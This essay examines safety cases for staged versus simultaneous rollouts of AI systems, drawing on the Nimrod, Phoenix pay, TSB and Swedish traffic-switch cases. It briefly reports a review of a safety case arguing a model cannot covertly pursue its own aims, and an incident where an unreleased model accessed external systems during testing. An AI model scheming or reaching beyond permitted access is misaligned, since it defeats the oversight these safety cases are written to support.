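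Under cautious assumptions, a clean record for the old version raises confidence in the new one only up to a point. In three worked cases, the assessor was 95% sure that the new version was no worse than the old. Confidence in the new version's safety peaked when the old one had completed roughly 500 million runs without a failure, and further clean runs reduced it. A clean record at first makes it less likely that both versions are bad, but as it grows, it increasingly supports the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one isn't. No hospital programme will come near 500 million clean hospital-days, but the result shows that a long record can't replace evidence about the change itself.

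Later research is somewhat encouraging. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work in which experience from before a software change strengthened the case for the new version when there was little data on it. But this work also relies on prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which is hard to claim for a language model.

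The supplier's history of successful updates is limited evidence that the next one will succeed. If n updates in a row have gone well and nothing else is known, the probability that the next will go well is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to the formula Littlewood and Strigini use. After CrowdStrike's first four pattern files caused no problems, this formula would have given a five in six chance of success for the fifth, which caused the 2024 outage. After 15 successful model changes, the probability would be 16 in 17. The formula also assumes that the updates are alike, but a new generation of model may differ greatly from the last.

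Much of what an operator learns in the first stage depends little on the model version. The hospitals still know which records are incomplete, how long it takes to train staff, whether staff report errors and whether the fallback works. They also have real cases on which to test the next model before anyone uses it.

Comparing two versions of a system on old cases can save experts a lot of time. Suppose a benefits office runs 10,000 past claims through the old and new versions, and they reach different decisions on 300. Experts need to check only those 300 to find out which version makes more mistakes on this sample, because where the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If the old version was wrong on 180 of the 300 and the new one on 120, the new version made 60 fewer mistakes. The comparison doesn't show how many mistakes the versions share, so experts should also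 check a random sample of the claims on which the versions agree.

The new version still needs its own small first stage, because old cases can't show how caseworkers will respond to it. If it writes more persuasive explanations, caseworkers may accept more of its mistakes, even if it makes fewer. The stage can be shorter if the comparison goes well and the assistant's authority stays the same.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a new version. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. They also wanted the company to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, which relied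 on the model lacking certain abilities, because the company was developing some of them. A hospital that gives its assistant new tools similarly has to decide whether it now has a new version, even if the model stays the same.

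## The safety case for a staged rollout

An operator deciding whether to extend an AI system has to consider contracts, staffing and fallbacks as well as the results from earlier stages. A safety case combines all of this in an argument that other people can check.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "From January to June, twenty hospitals can use version 4 of the assistant to draft discharge letters without adding to the risk for patients." Its writers divide this claim into sub-claims, for example that pharmacists will catch dangerous doses and that doctors can still write the letters themselves. Each sub-claim needs evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports it.

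*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in a safety case as a bridge between evidence and claim. Suppose pharmacists checked 2,000 letters at the first five hospitals and found two dangerous errors. This supports a claim about twenty other hospitals only if the letters were a fair sample and the pharmacists at those hospitals will be as careful. The argument is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case template that goes straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks to the evidence.

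A safety case also has to state where it stops applying. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to identify every limit and condition on which safety depends. For a hospital AI assistant, these might include the model version, the kinds of letter it drafts, its permissions and the minimum number of pharmacists on duty.

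*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists events that should trigger a review of the whole case: model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and news of new threats. Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn a claim.

### From nuclear plants to AI

Britain created its nuclear inspectorate after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says operators licensed under the Act must write safety cases and review them periodically.

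The nuclear regulator expects a satisfactory safety case before a plant moves to construction, commissioning, operation or decommissioning. Each case should build on the previous stage and state any constraints on later stages. Fuel processing plants often run on non-radioactive material first, much as an AI system can run in shadow mode. In an AI rollout, however, each stage usually looks much like the last, so managers may treat its safety case as a formality.

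A bad safety case can make people less careful. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers had declared the aircraft safe in a recent safety case, even though 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been dealt with properly. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

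Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted them shorter and written in-house with front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", though Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence rejected that approach.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies. The six outside reviewers of DeepMind's case found that it did not define "severe harm". They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant one division or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. The reviewers warned that even a good case becomes unreliable if its owners write it once and set it aside. They attributed these gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind alone. They were also unsure whether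 the company had used the case to make a deployment decision.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building a model and base them mainly on tests that found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers start their safety case during design and use it to record the decisions that make the aircraft safe. A hospital that buys a finished model can't change how the supplier trained it, but it can start its own safety case early, while it is choosing the model's tasks, permissions and staffing.

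### Six premises

The safety case for a stage has to cover only that stage, as in the bootstrapping method for driverless cars. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in the same way, with regulators at first needing confidence only in a small fleet for about six months. An AI rollout can follow this pattern if six premises hold:

1. The harm possible in a stage is bounded and bearable.
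2. A serious defect will become apparent within the stage.
3. What holds in one stage holds in the next.
4. Someone will stop at a failed gate.
5. The old way of working still functions.
6. Running old and new side by side is itself safe.

### Premise 1: the harm is bounded and bearable

An operator can sometimes calculate the worst case. Suppose five benefits offices each let an AI system approve up to 200 payments a day, with a limit of €500 per payment. Even if every approval were wrong, the loss would be at most €500,000 a day. Separate software should enforce the limits, because a faulty AI system might exceed them.

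Starting with a few sites, or even one, doesn't limit the harm if a single site can affect many others. The reviewers of DeepMind's case cite Knight Capital, a US trading firm that released faulty software in 2012. Within 45 minutes the software sent more than four million orders into the market, and the firm lost over $460 million. An AI system in a grid control room could also cause damage far outside the building. In such places the operator has to limit the harm by restricting what the system may do.

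Whether the harm is bearable is partly a moral question. A few injuries at five hospitals may look tolerable to a national planner, but not to the patients, who probably did not choose to be in the first stage. British nuclear operators must show that they have reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable, so they can't skip a cheap safeguard just because the remaining risk is small. The same rule would suit the first stage of a hospital rollout.

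### Premise 2: a serious defect will become apparent

Modifications that began in the 1960s meant that fuel could touch hot pipes in the Nimrod aircraft, but the fatal fire did not happen until 2006. No practical trial would have lasted that long. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had been warnings, however. Haddon-Cave says they caused no alarm, and calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a fault until it no longer worries them.

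The premise that a stage will reveal defects is easier to defend if the operator limits it to defects that cause harm often and quickly enough to appear during the stage, and relies on the fallback for the rest. The operator can also test whether staff would notice defects. For example, a hospital could plant fifty known errors in draft letters, with a safeguard to stop any from reaching patients. If pharmacists report forty, about one in five errors of that kind goes unnoticed.

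This premise conflicts with the first, because a smaller stage makes the possible harm easier to bear but defects harder to find.

### Premise 3: what holds in one stage holds in the next

Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification. An AI supplier, however, may change a model without notice. The operator therefore needs a contract that keeps the same version available through the current and next stages, and must test any configuration change.

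The sites will still differ. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a driverless car that moves to a second city after 69 million miles without a death in the first. The assessor is 80% confident that the car will be safer in the second city. Even so, under cautious assumptions, the car needs significantly more testing there to support the claim that it is 100 times safer than human drivers.

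An operator can therefore apply only part of what it has learned to later stages. If the first hospitals' safety record depended on pharmacists checking every letter, the safety case should state, as the nuclear regulator advises, that later stages require the same check, so that nobody drops it to save money.

### Premise 4: someone will stop at a failed gate

Canada's Phoenix pay system was ordinary software, but its history is useful evidence about how managers behave under pressure. Phoenix replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). It launched in two waves, starting with 34 departments and agencies in February 2016.

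The executives in charge had planned a pilot in one department to check whether Phoenix was ready for the whole government. They cancelled it in June 2015 because of major defects in critical functions, according to a summary published by Poland's audit office, NIK. Those defects should have stopped the rollout, but the executives launched Phoenix without testing it as a whole system.

ITBusiness.ca's *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’* reported that the auditor general concluded Phoenix executives had put schedule and budget ahead of functionality and security. He called their decision to go ahead unreasonable given what they knew at the time. Global News reported that they had ignored or failed to understand warnings. The department also did not tell the Treasury Board, which could have given it more money, that it had removed or postponed some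 functions. Phoenix cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and affected the finances of tens of thousands of employees. Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* reported that about ten years after the launch, the auditor general found only limited progress on the backlog.

An AI rollout would put managers under similar pressure. A manager who misses a launch date is blamed immediately, while the harm from a bad launch comes later and falls mostly on other people. Stopping can look like admitting that someone wasted the money already spent, even though continuing wouldn't recover it. If the finance ministry has already cut the budget by the expected savings, even a short delay creates a deficit. Targets for speed of adoption, such as the United Arab Emirates' two-year goal, add to the pressure because officials can meet them only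 by moving more services to AI.

The chance that someone will stop belongs in the earlier calculation of when staging is worthwhile. If g is the probability that managers act on a failed gate, staging is worthwhile when

g × p × f × L > D

If managers ignore half of all failed gates, staging prevents only half the harm it could. Staging may even make matters worse if staff and the public trust the system more because it has "passed" several gates.

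*Phoenix payroll project lessons learned*, from the New Zealand government's Digital.govt.nz, recommends independent reviews at key decision points, most importantly before going live. Independent reviews may not be enough because, as Haddon-Cave complained, auditors of safety cases often check whether staff followed the process, not whether the argument is sound. The reviewers therefore need to see the raw results and talk to the people using the system.

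The finance ministry could count savings only after the system has passed a gate, and set aside enough money to run the old system during a delay. Permission for each stage could also expire on a fixed date, so that managers have to sign a new decision to continue. An operator that publishes its gate conditions in advance will find it harder to cancel a test quietly.

The best evidence for this premise is a record of having stopped before. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. So a company under strong commercial pressure can stop, but OpenAI did so after an incident, and delaying a training run is easier than withdrawing a working system from hundreds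 of offices.

Canada's replacement for Phoenix is less encouraging. According to a later audit described in Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce*, a central lesson of Phoenix was that the government should simplify its pay rules before launching a new system. But the rules were still complicated, and to avoid delays the department was customising the new system to fit them.

### Premise 5: the old way of working still functions

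CISA and its partners warn about the loss of manual skills. Some staff forget how to do the work, others leave, and new recruits may never learn it. Returning to manual work is therefore easiest at the start of a rollout, when the operator knows least about whether it needs to.

Suppose a region brings AI into 100 benefits offices in four steps. At first, the offices can do all their work by hand, but once an office starts using AI, its capacity for manual work falls by an assumed 20% every six months.

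| Months since the start | Offices that have used AI | Experience in office-months | Share of the region's work that staff could do by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 99% |
| 12 | 25 | 180 | 94% |
| 18 | 60 | 540 | 83% |
| 24 | 100 | 1,140 | 67% |
| 36 | 100 | 2,340 | 43% |

After six months, the region could go back to working without AI with almost no difficulty, but it has only 30 office-months of experience to base that decision on. After three years, it has nearly eighty times as much experience, but staff can handle less than half the claims without AI if the region then discovers a serious defect.

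Regular practice would help staff stay able to work without AI. CISA and its partners suggest training plant staff to check an AI system's output against other instruments or their own senses, which also keeps them familiar with the equipment. Benefits offices could work without AI one day every two weeks. If this halved the loss of capacity to 10% every six months, the region could still do 82% of its work by hand after two years, and 67% after three. Practice would therefore give the region about one more year in this example, but it would take staff time that managers will be tempted to cut when the AI is working well.

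Besides skill, the region needs someone to update the old software whenever the law changes and renew its licences, and it needs to keep enough desks and people. The Phoenix programme also centralised pay services for nearly half of the departments and agencies, which had previously paid their own employees. A department that has handed over this work can't resume it just by turning the old software back on.

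The operator should measure manual capacity in timed drills and set a minimum as a gate condition. If the minimum is 80%, the rollout must pause when capacity falls below that level, even if the AI has made no serious mistakes. That pause would be hard to defend in public, so this premise depends on the previous one.

An operator may reasonably decide to give up manual work eventually. It then needs a different fallback, such as simpler automation or a second supplier's system, and a new safety case showing that the fallback works. The risk is that the operator gradually loses its manual fallback without anyone deciding to replace it.

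### Premise 6: running old and new side by side is safe

During a staged rollout, some sites use the new system while others still use the old one. CISA and its partners note that older industrial equipment often lacks standard data formats, which makes it hard to connect to AI systems. Hospitals could have a similar problem. If a patient moves from a hospital where an AI assistant maintains the medication list to one where doctors type it in, a drug that the first hospital had stopped might reappear on the list, even if both systems are working as intended.

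This is a valid argument for a faster rollout, because such errors become less common once every site uses the same system. But an operator can also reduce them by deciding which record takes precedence when two disagree, testing transfers in both directions and limiting the number of versions in use.

The British nuclear regulator lets operators justify a change to a plant outside its normal operating rules, but only for a limited period. An AI rollout could treat the mixed period the same way. The end date must not give managers another reason to ignore a failed gate. When it arrives, they should have to renew the justification or go back to the old system.

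### A sketch for one region

Suppose the region with 100 benefits offices uses AI to draft decisions, and a caseworker approves each one. After twelve months, 25 offices use it and officials want to extend it to 60. Their top claim is that 60 offices can use version 3 for this task for the next six months without making more wrong decisions than they would without AI.

| Claim at this gate | Evidence | At the next gate |
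|---|---|---|
| 1. A week of faulty drafts would affect at most 60,000 claims, and staff could correct them within a month | Daily limits, a record of every draft, a timed correction drill | Argue again, because 100 offices would handle 100,000 claims a week |
| 2. Staff will notice within two weeks if more than 2% of drafts are wrong | Planted errors and random checks | Repeat the tests; the argument stands if staff still catch as many errors |
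| 3. The 35 new offices are similar enough to the first 25 | Comparison of staffing, types of claim and records; a fixed model version | Argue again, because different offices would join |
| 4. The regional inspector can and will stop the rollout | Written powers, money for a six-month delay, earlier decisions to stop | Argue again, because more money and reputations would depend on finishing |
| 5. Offices can do at least 80% of their work by hand | A timed drill, with a result of 94% | Argue again, because the share would have fallen to 83% |
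| 6. Offices can exchange claims safely between the old and new systems | Test transfers in both directions | Check again; the argument stands if formats and versions are the same |

Officials would have to argue claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 again at every gate, even if nobody had changed the AI system. They would also have to recheck claims 2 and 6, but would need a new argument for them only if the results or the conditions had changed.

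The region would still pass its manual capacity test at the last gate, with 83%. Six months after all the offices had joined, the share would be 67%, well below the minimum, but no gate would remain at which anyone had to check it. Before approving the last step, officials should therefore set a date for another review and decide what they will do if the region fails it.

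## The safety case for a simultaneous rollout

A government that switches on an AI system at every hospital on the same day gives up the chance to learn from the first few. It must therefore know before the launch much of what a staged rollout would teach it along the way. At its strongest, the case for going ahead rests on four premises:

1. Either running old and new side by side is more dangerous than a clean switch, or waiting costs more than staging saves.
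2. Tests before launch cover the conditions of full operation.
3. The operator can reverse the change everywhere, or reserves can carry the service through a total failure.
4. A serious common defect is improbable enough.

The first premise gives the reason to want a simultaneous rollout, and the other three are meant to show that it would be safe. The third and fourth can partly substitute for each other, since an operator with ample reserves can accept a fairly high chance of a defect, and fewer reserves are needed if the operator is nearly certain that its system has none.

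Two well-documented changeovers can be used to test these premises, though neither involved AI. Sweden moved its road traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967. TSB, a British retail bank, moved about five million customers to a new computer platform over one weekend in April 2018.

### When old and new can't share the road

When Sweden switched to driving on the right, it could not let a tenth of its drivers start early, because they would have met the others head-on. Even practicing beforehand could do harm, as Baldwin explained in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. In simulations, drivers who switched from left to right and back again made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left. A survey of Swedes who had driven abroad confirmed this.

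Before Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, the authorities staged the preparations. They put up many new signs early and covered some of them, and they painted the new road markings in white while drivers still obeyed the old yellow ones. Some 1,500 new buses had doors on both sides. Only the change of side happened all at once, at five o'clock on a Sunday morning. An AI operator could likewise install software and train staff over many months before a single launch date.

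Even Sweden's switch to right-hand traffic went no further than necessary. The government's bill (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963) covered roads and trams but left out railways and the underground, where trains run on their own tracks. Hospitals that send each other medication lists need a common data format, just as cars on the same road need to keep to the same side, but they don't need a common AI model. A health service could change the format everywhere on one day and then introduce the AI assistant hospital by hospital. The danger of running old and new systems side by side therefore usually justifies a simultaneous change only in what the sites exchange, which may be a small part of the system.

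Supporters of a simultaneous rollout can point out that staff move between sites. A nurse who is used to an assistant that checks doses may forget to check them at a hospital that doesn't have one. An operator could reduce this risk by staging the rollout region by region, so that most people who change hospitals stay with the same system. But nearby hospitals then couldn't back each other up if the system failed.

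TSB had more choice than Sweden. It had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still used Lloyds' computers, under a contract that let it do so until 2024. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a platform that Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. TSB could probably have kept some customers on each platform during the move, since banks with different systems pay each other every day. IBM, which TSB brought in after the failure, described a similar project in which a financial organisation opened its new platform to the project team, then staff, then selected customers, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

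The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB's board, accepted the main argument for moving everyone together, calling a single event the "fastest, cheapest and least complex way to proceed". But it found that TSB had given too little thought to the risks and that nobody had shown the board a full range of alternatives.

TSB told a parliamentary committee that it had completed a "phased migration". It had moved cash machines, card payments and other functions to the new platform earlier, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) described the migration as a predominantly single event. Both descriptions are defensible, because TSB staged the change by function but moved nearly all its customers at once. An AI programme that adds transcription, then record search, then prescribing advice, launching each at every hospital on the same day, would be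 staged in the same limited sense.

### What waiting costs

The other half of the first premise is that delay may cost more than it saves. According to Baldwin, the estimated cost of switching Sweden to right-hand driving rose from 16 million kronor in 1943 to 215 million in 1959 and more than 600 million by 1967, though rising prices and traffic must explain much of the increase. Sweden also gained no experience of right-hand driving while it waited, whereas the sites that wait in a staged rollout get results from the first group.

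For a single first stage, an operator can calculate whether those results are worth the wait. Suppose n of the N sites run the system for S days while the others wait. Let p be the probability of a serious hidden defect, and b the benefit per site per day if the system is sound. L is now the harm the defect does per site per day, and D is the number of days until someone detects it, at most S.

If the system is defective, staging spares N − n sites D days of harm. If it is sound, those sites lose S days of benefit. Staging pays when

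p(N − n)LD > (1 − p)(N − n)bS

The number of waiting sites cancels out, which leaves

pLD > (1 − p)bS

With p = 0.05, D = 10, S = 90 and b = 1, L must exceed 171 to justify the wait, so a day with the defect would have to do more harm at a site than 171 days of normal use do good. If an AI system saves a benefits office €1,000 a day, and the office handles 200 claims a day, the defect would have to cost more than €855 per claim. Many defects are less serious than that, which makes a 90-day wait harder to justify.

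This calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the number of failed sites. But failures do more damage when no working sites are left to help. Suppose the harm per site is five times greater when all sites fail together, with N = 100 and n = 10. A simultaneous rollout then risks 500L a day and a staged one 10L, so staging pays when

p(5N − n)LD > (1 − p)(N − n)bS

The threshold for L falls to about 31, or €157 per claim. The table shows how it also depends on the length of the stage, with the other values unchanged.

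| Length of first stage | L must exceed, if harm is proportional to sites | L must exceed, if harm per site is five times greater when all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 19 | 3.5 |
| 30 days | 57 | 10 |
| 90 days | 171 | 31 |
| 180 days | 342 | 63 |

An operator that is confident of detecting any serious defect within ten days has no reason to wait ninety days. For that operator, large losses from delay are a reason to shorten the first stage, but rarely a reason to skip it. If the operator is not confident, the ten-day figure for D was too optimistic, and a longer D makes the defect harder to catch and more harmful.

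The formula also assumes that every serious defect appears during the stage and stops causing harm once someone detects it, and that a defective system does no good. Its most doubtful assumption is that ten sites detect a defect as quickly as a hundred. Suppose a defect causes one serious accident per 1,000 site-days, and staff recognise the pattern at the third accident. Ten sites would need about 300 days to reach that point, and a hundred sites about 30. Three accidents would happen either way, so staging would delay the benefit without preventing any harm.

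This is a good argument for a simultaneous rollout when people discover defects through a few separate accidents, but it is weaker if they need time to investigate. If ten days pass between the third accident and the decision to switch the system off, a hundred sites would have one more accident on average, while ten sites would have 0.1. Staging prevents the most harm when a defect hits all exposed sites at once and staff are still working out the cause, as in the Cloudflare outage.

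TSB expected its new platform to save £160 million a year, so a 90-day delay would have cost it about £40 million. Computer Weekly put the cost of the failure at hundreds of millions of pounds. If that means at least £200 million, and a 90-day trial with some customers would have prevented the failure, the trial would have been worthwhile for the bank at any chance of failure above about one in six. Counting the harm to customers would lower that threshold.

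### Security fixes and early access for defenders

Delay is most dangerous with security fixes, because attackers can study a released fix to find the flaw it repairs. Under the weekly rings described earlier, sixty of a hundred hospitals would wait three weeks for a fix. If attackers needed five days to build an attack from it, the hundred hospitals would be exposed for a total of 1,248 hospital-days, compared with zero under a simultaneous release.

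It would also be zero if the supplier completed the same stages within a day. Testing a fix on a small first group for a few hours would show whether it crashes computers at once, as the faulty CrowdStrike file did, but not whether it slightly changes an assistant's medical advice. If the fix is urgent, an operator may reasonably accept the risk of such a change and watch the assistant's answers closely afterwards.

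In 2026, AI laboratories gave some trusted defenders of infrastructure early access to models that are very good at finding weaknesses in software, so that defenders could repair the weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. This staged access is meant to support fast repairs everywhere. Once a supplier publishes a fix, every user needs it quickly, including small hospitals that never had access to the model.

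Early access can also make the second and fourth premises harder to satisfy. If a model finds hundreds of weaknesses in a short time, operators have to install hundreds of fixes, with less time to test each one. Giving defenders access also creates the risk that a defect in the model, or misuse of it, could affect many infrastructure companies at once. Restricting the model to searching and reporting would limit that risk without slowing repairs much.

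### Testing for full operation

Sweden could not test right-hand traffic on its own roads before the change, so researchers compared how drivers positioned their cars in Sweden and in Denmark, which already drove on the right. They found no substantial difference. They also photographed Swedish pedestrians and found that 70% looked right before leaving the kerb, while only 15% looked left, where the nearest cars would come from after the change. In the first days after the change, nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings. Even so, a report in late October found that about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before the change.

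No country has yet run one general-purpose AI system with real authority in all its hospitals, so there is no earlier case like Denmark's to study. TSB's situation was closer to this one. Its platform was a heavily modified version of one that worked in Spain, but nobody had run the British version at full scale.

TSB tested a great deal. TSB (2019) counted nine successful dress rehearsals and transition events, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, a number equal to about 0.03% of its customers. The platform used two data centres that were supposed to share the work. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy load, but a few weeks before the launch it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that staff made this decision informally, did not document it and did not identify it as a risk to report to the board.

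After the launch, the two centres turned out to differ in places where they should have been identical. TSB's other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, concluded in its *Final Notice* (2022) that the full test would probably have found the configuration problem that kept customers out of internet and mobile banking. The Prudential Regulation Authority was more cautious and wrote only of a lost opportunity to find some of the faults. IBM also found, in an early report, that the performance tests had not proved that the platform had enough capacity. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* noted that TSB called those findings preliminary, since IBM had been at work for only three days.

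An AI operator can test an assistant under full load by sending it recorded requests from all the hospitals at once. It could also run the assistant at every hospital in shadow mode, where its output is reviewed but not used. In 90 days, a hundred hospitals would produce 9,000 hospital-days of output, compared with 900 from ten hospitals, and the sample would include the quirks of every hospital's records. This is probably the best reply to the objection that a simultaneous rollout must start without evidence.

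The second premise is easier to defend for an assistant that transcribes notes than for one that recommends treatment, because shadow mode can't show how staff will act on advice. To find that out, the operator would need to let some staff act on the advice before the launch, which amounts to a small first stage.

### No way back

TSB could not return to Lloyds' computers once it had moved its customers' data. Problems began on the Sunday evening, as soon as customers could log in. On Monday only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, compared with between about 65% and 80% on the mobile app.

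Customers then phoned the bank. It had prepared for up to 50% more calls, but a configuration fault left it with only about a quarter of the planned lines. Calls also took longer than usual, which roughly quadrupled the demand on the service. Customers who reached the automated system waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Others went to the branches, where the software was also failing. Customers can normally use the telephone or a branch when internet banking fails, but the same migration had weakened all three.

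The Financial Conduct Authority found that TSB's written incident plans covered only the first 48 hours, and that the bank had rehearsed on the assumption that staff would solve problems within days. TSB did not return to normal operation until 10 December, more than seven months later. It had received 225,492 complaints by April 2019 and paid £32.7 million in redress. The two regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

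Sweden could hardly have reversed its change either. It would have had to move all the signs and signals again, and the simulations suggest that drivers would have made more mistakes after returning to the left. But it could slow traffic down. Traffic stopped for five hours in most of the country and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm. The authorities also lowered speed limits, raising some of them again by the end of October. The lower speeds gave drivers who made mistakes, and everyone nearby, more time to correct them.

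Baldwin reported that in the first two months, fatal accidents were far below the seasonal average and total accidents were about average. Slower traffic and greater caution probably explain part of this result. Stockholm also changed its street plan on the same day, so its accident figures don't show the effect of changing sides alone. By 1969, accident rates had returned to their earlier level.

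A benefits office could copy the Swedish approach by launching in a quiet month, with extra staff and a lower daily limit on claims. That would make the third premise more plausible but would reduce the early gains. A grid control room has far less freedom to slow down, because it has to meet demand as it comes.

Supporters of a simultaneous rollout can point out that reserves are greatest on launch day, when everyone still remembers the old way of working. If all hundred benefits offices in the earlier example started together, the region would have 600 office-months of experience after six months and could still do 80% of its work by hand. The staged programme would need 18 months to reach 540 office-months, and the region could then do 83% of its work by hand. The two programmes lose about the same amount of skill for a similar amount of experience, but the simultaneous one provides that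 experience a year sooner.

This argument works for defects that appear after a certain amount of use. Other defects, such as errors that show up in the annual accounts, appear only after a certain time. Twelve months after the start, the staged programme could still do 94% of its work by hand, while the simultaneous one could do only 64%.

### How improbable is improbable enough?

TSB told the Financial Conduct Authority that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought an incident on that scale might occur. It thus neglected the third premise, about reserves, because it was confident in the fourth, that failure was improbable. An operator should argue for the two separately. Otherwise, if it is wrong that failure is improbable, it would also be left without reserves.

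TSB had reasons for doubt before the launch. The Prudential Regulation Authority described it as the first major British bank to attempt a migration of this scale and complexity. SABIS had no experience of managing British subcontractors, and it depended on 85 other companies. Some functions that TSB moved early had suffered outages or fallen below agreed service levels, but the bank was reassured because it expected the platform to mature before the main launch.

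The evidence of readiness was weak. SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence in the platform, but its suppliers' confirmations were partly statements of intention or expectation, and all but one listed unfinished tasks or tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023). According to the Bank of England, he had not considered carefully enough whether to investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready. Tech Monitor quoted a finding from Slaughter and May's review that TSB had left major categories of defect out of its count. The board disagreed with parts of the review and maintained that the information it had at the time indicated readiness.

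The delay formula gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence needs to be. If harm is proportional to the number of sites, a simultaneous rollout is the better choice only when

p < bS / (LD + bS)

For a defect with L = 1,000 and the other quantities unchanged, p must be below about 0.9%. If harm per site is five times greater when all sites fail together, p must be below about 0.17%.

A supplier can seldom show that the first launch of a new system has a low enough chance of causing serious trouble. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for a run of successes, the supplier would need about 110 similar launches without serious trouble to bring the estimated chance of it at the next launch below 0.9%, and about 600 to bring it below 1 in 600. A supplier can build such a record for routine changes, such as updates to letter templates, so releasing those to everyone at once may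 be reasonable. Building one for new language models is much harder because they arrive less often and differ more from one another.

Sweden's successful switch to driving on the right is weak evidence for this premise. A survey found that the average driver had slipped back to the left at least once, but drivers slipped at different moments, and others could brake or swerve. Sites that share a defective AI model would all go wrong on the same kind of case, so none could correct the others.

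### Who waits and who goes first

In a staged rollout, patients at the later hospitals wait for a system that may help them. Their complaint is strongest when good evidence of the benefit already exists and the supplier could serve every hospital immediately. It is weaker at the start, when nobody knows whether the system does more good than harm, and grows as good results come in from the first sites. Managers who delay the next stage after the results have met its conditions owe the waiting patients an explanation.

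In a staged rollout, patients at the first hospitals can object that they bear the risk of a test from which everyone else learns. A simultaneous rollout would expose everyone on the same day, but it wouldn't make those patients any safer. With the same system and launch date, they would face the same defect either way, and a simultaneous rollout would leave them no unaffected hospital to go to. People who value equal treatment for its own sake may still give some weight to the complaint that others escape the risk, but an operator could satisfy that complaint just by exposing more people to harm.

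Changing everything on the same date does not guarantee that everyone faces equal risk. In the first weeks after Sweden switched to driving on the right, injury accidents involving bicycles and mopeds were above average, even though total accidents were not. The bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system together, but the Financial Conduct Authority found that it had not prepared well enough to identify vulnerable customers, which caused some of them extra stress.

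The choice of the first sites can also be unfair. If a ministry starts with the best-funded hospitals, their patients get the benefits first when the system works. If it starts with the poorest, it may seem to be experimenting on people with little power to refuse. A lottery gives every hospital the same chance of going early and makes the first group more representative. The ministry could also pay for extra staff at the early sites and promise compensation for harm, since people there take a risk on behalf of others.

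Patients rarely get to choose whether their hospital volunteers for the early stage of a rollout, though those who distrust the system may be able to use another hospital for a while if one is near enough. Swedish drivers had no such option when the country switched to driving on the right, a change that 83% of voters had opposed in a 1955 referendum. But parliament decided the matter openly in 1963 and gave people more than three years to prepare. Nearly two months after the switch, 57% were in favour and 20% against. People who depend on a hospital or benefits office get no comparable notice when an overnight update brings in a new AI model.

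## Power grids: phasing AI into one connected network

A mistake in one part of a power grid can affect all the others, whereas a mistake at one benefits office doesn't stop the office in the next town from working. A grid stores little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use from second to second. An interconnection is a network whose generators turn in step, so every site in it shares one frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. The generators speed up when supply exceeds demand and slow down when it falls short, which raises or lowers the frequency across the whole network.

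How fast the frequency starts to change depends on the size of the imbalance and on the energy in the spinning generators:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the surplus power and S the capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds the generators could supply their full output from the energy of their rotation alone. Suppose generators with a capacity of 100,000 MW and an H of 4 seconds run at 60 hertz, and customers using 4,000 MW suddenly disconnect. The frequency starts to rise at 0.3 hertz per second. Automatic controls have to cut output within seconds, before the frequency rises so far that generators disconnect to prevent damage.

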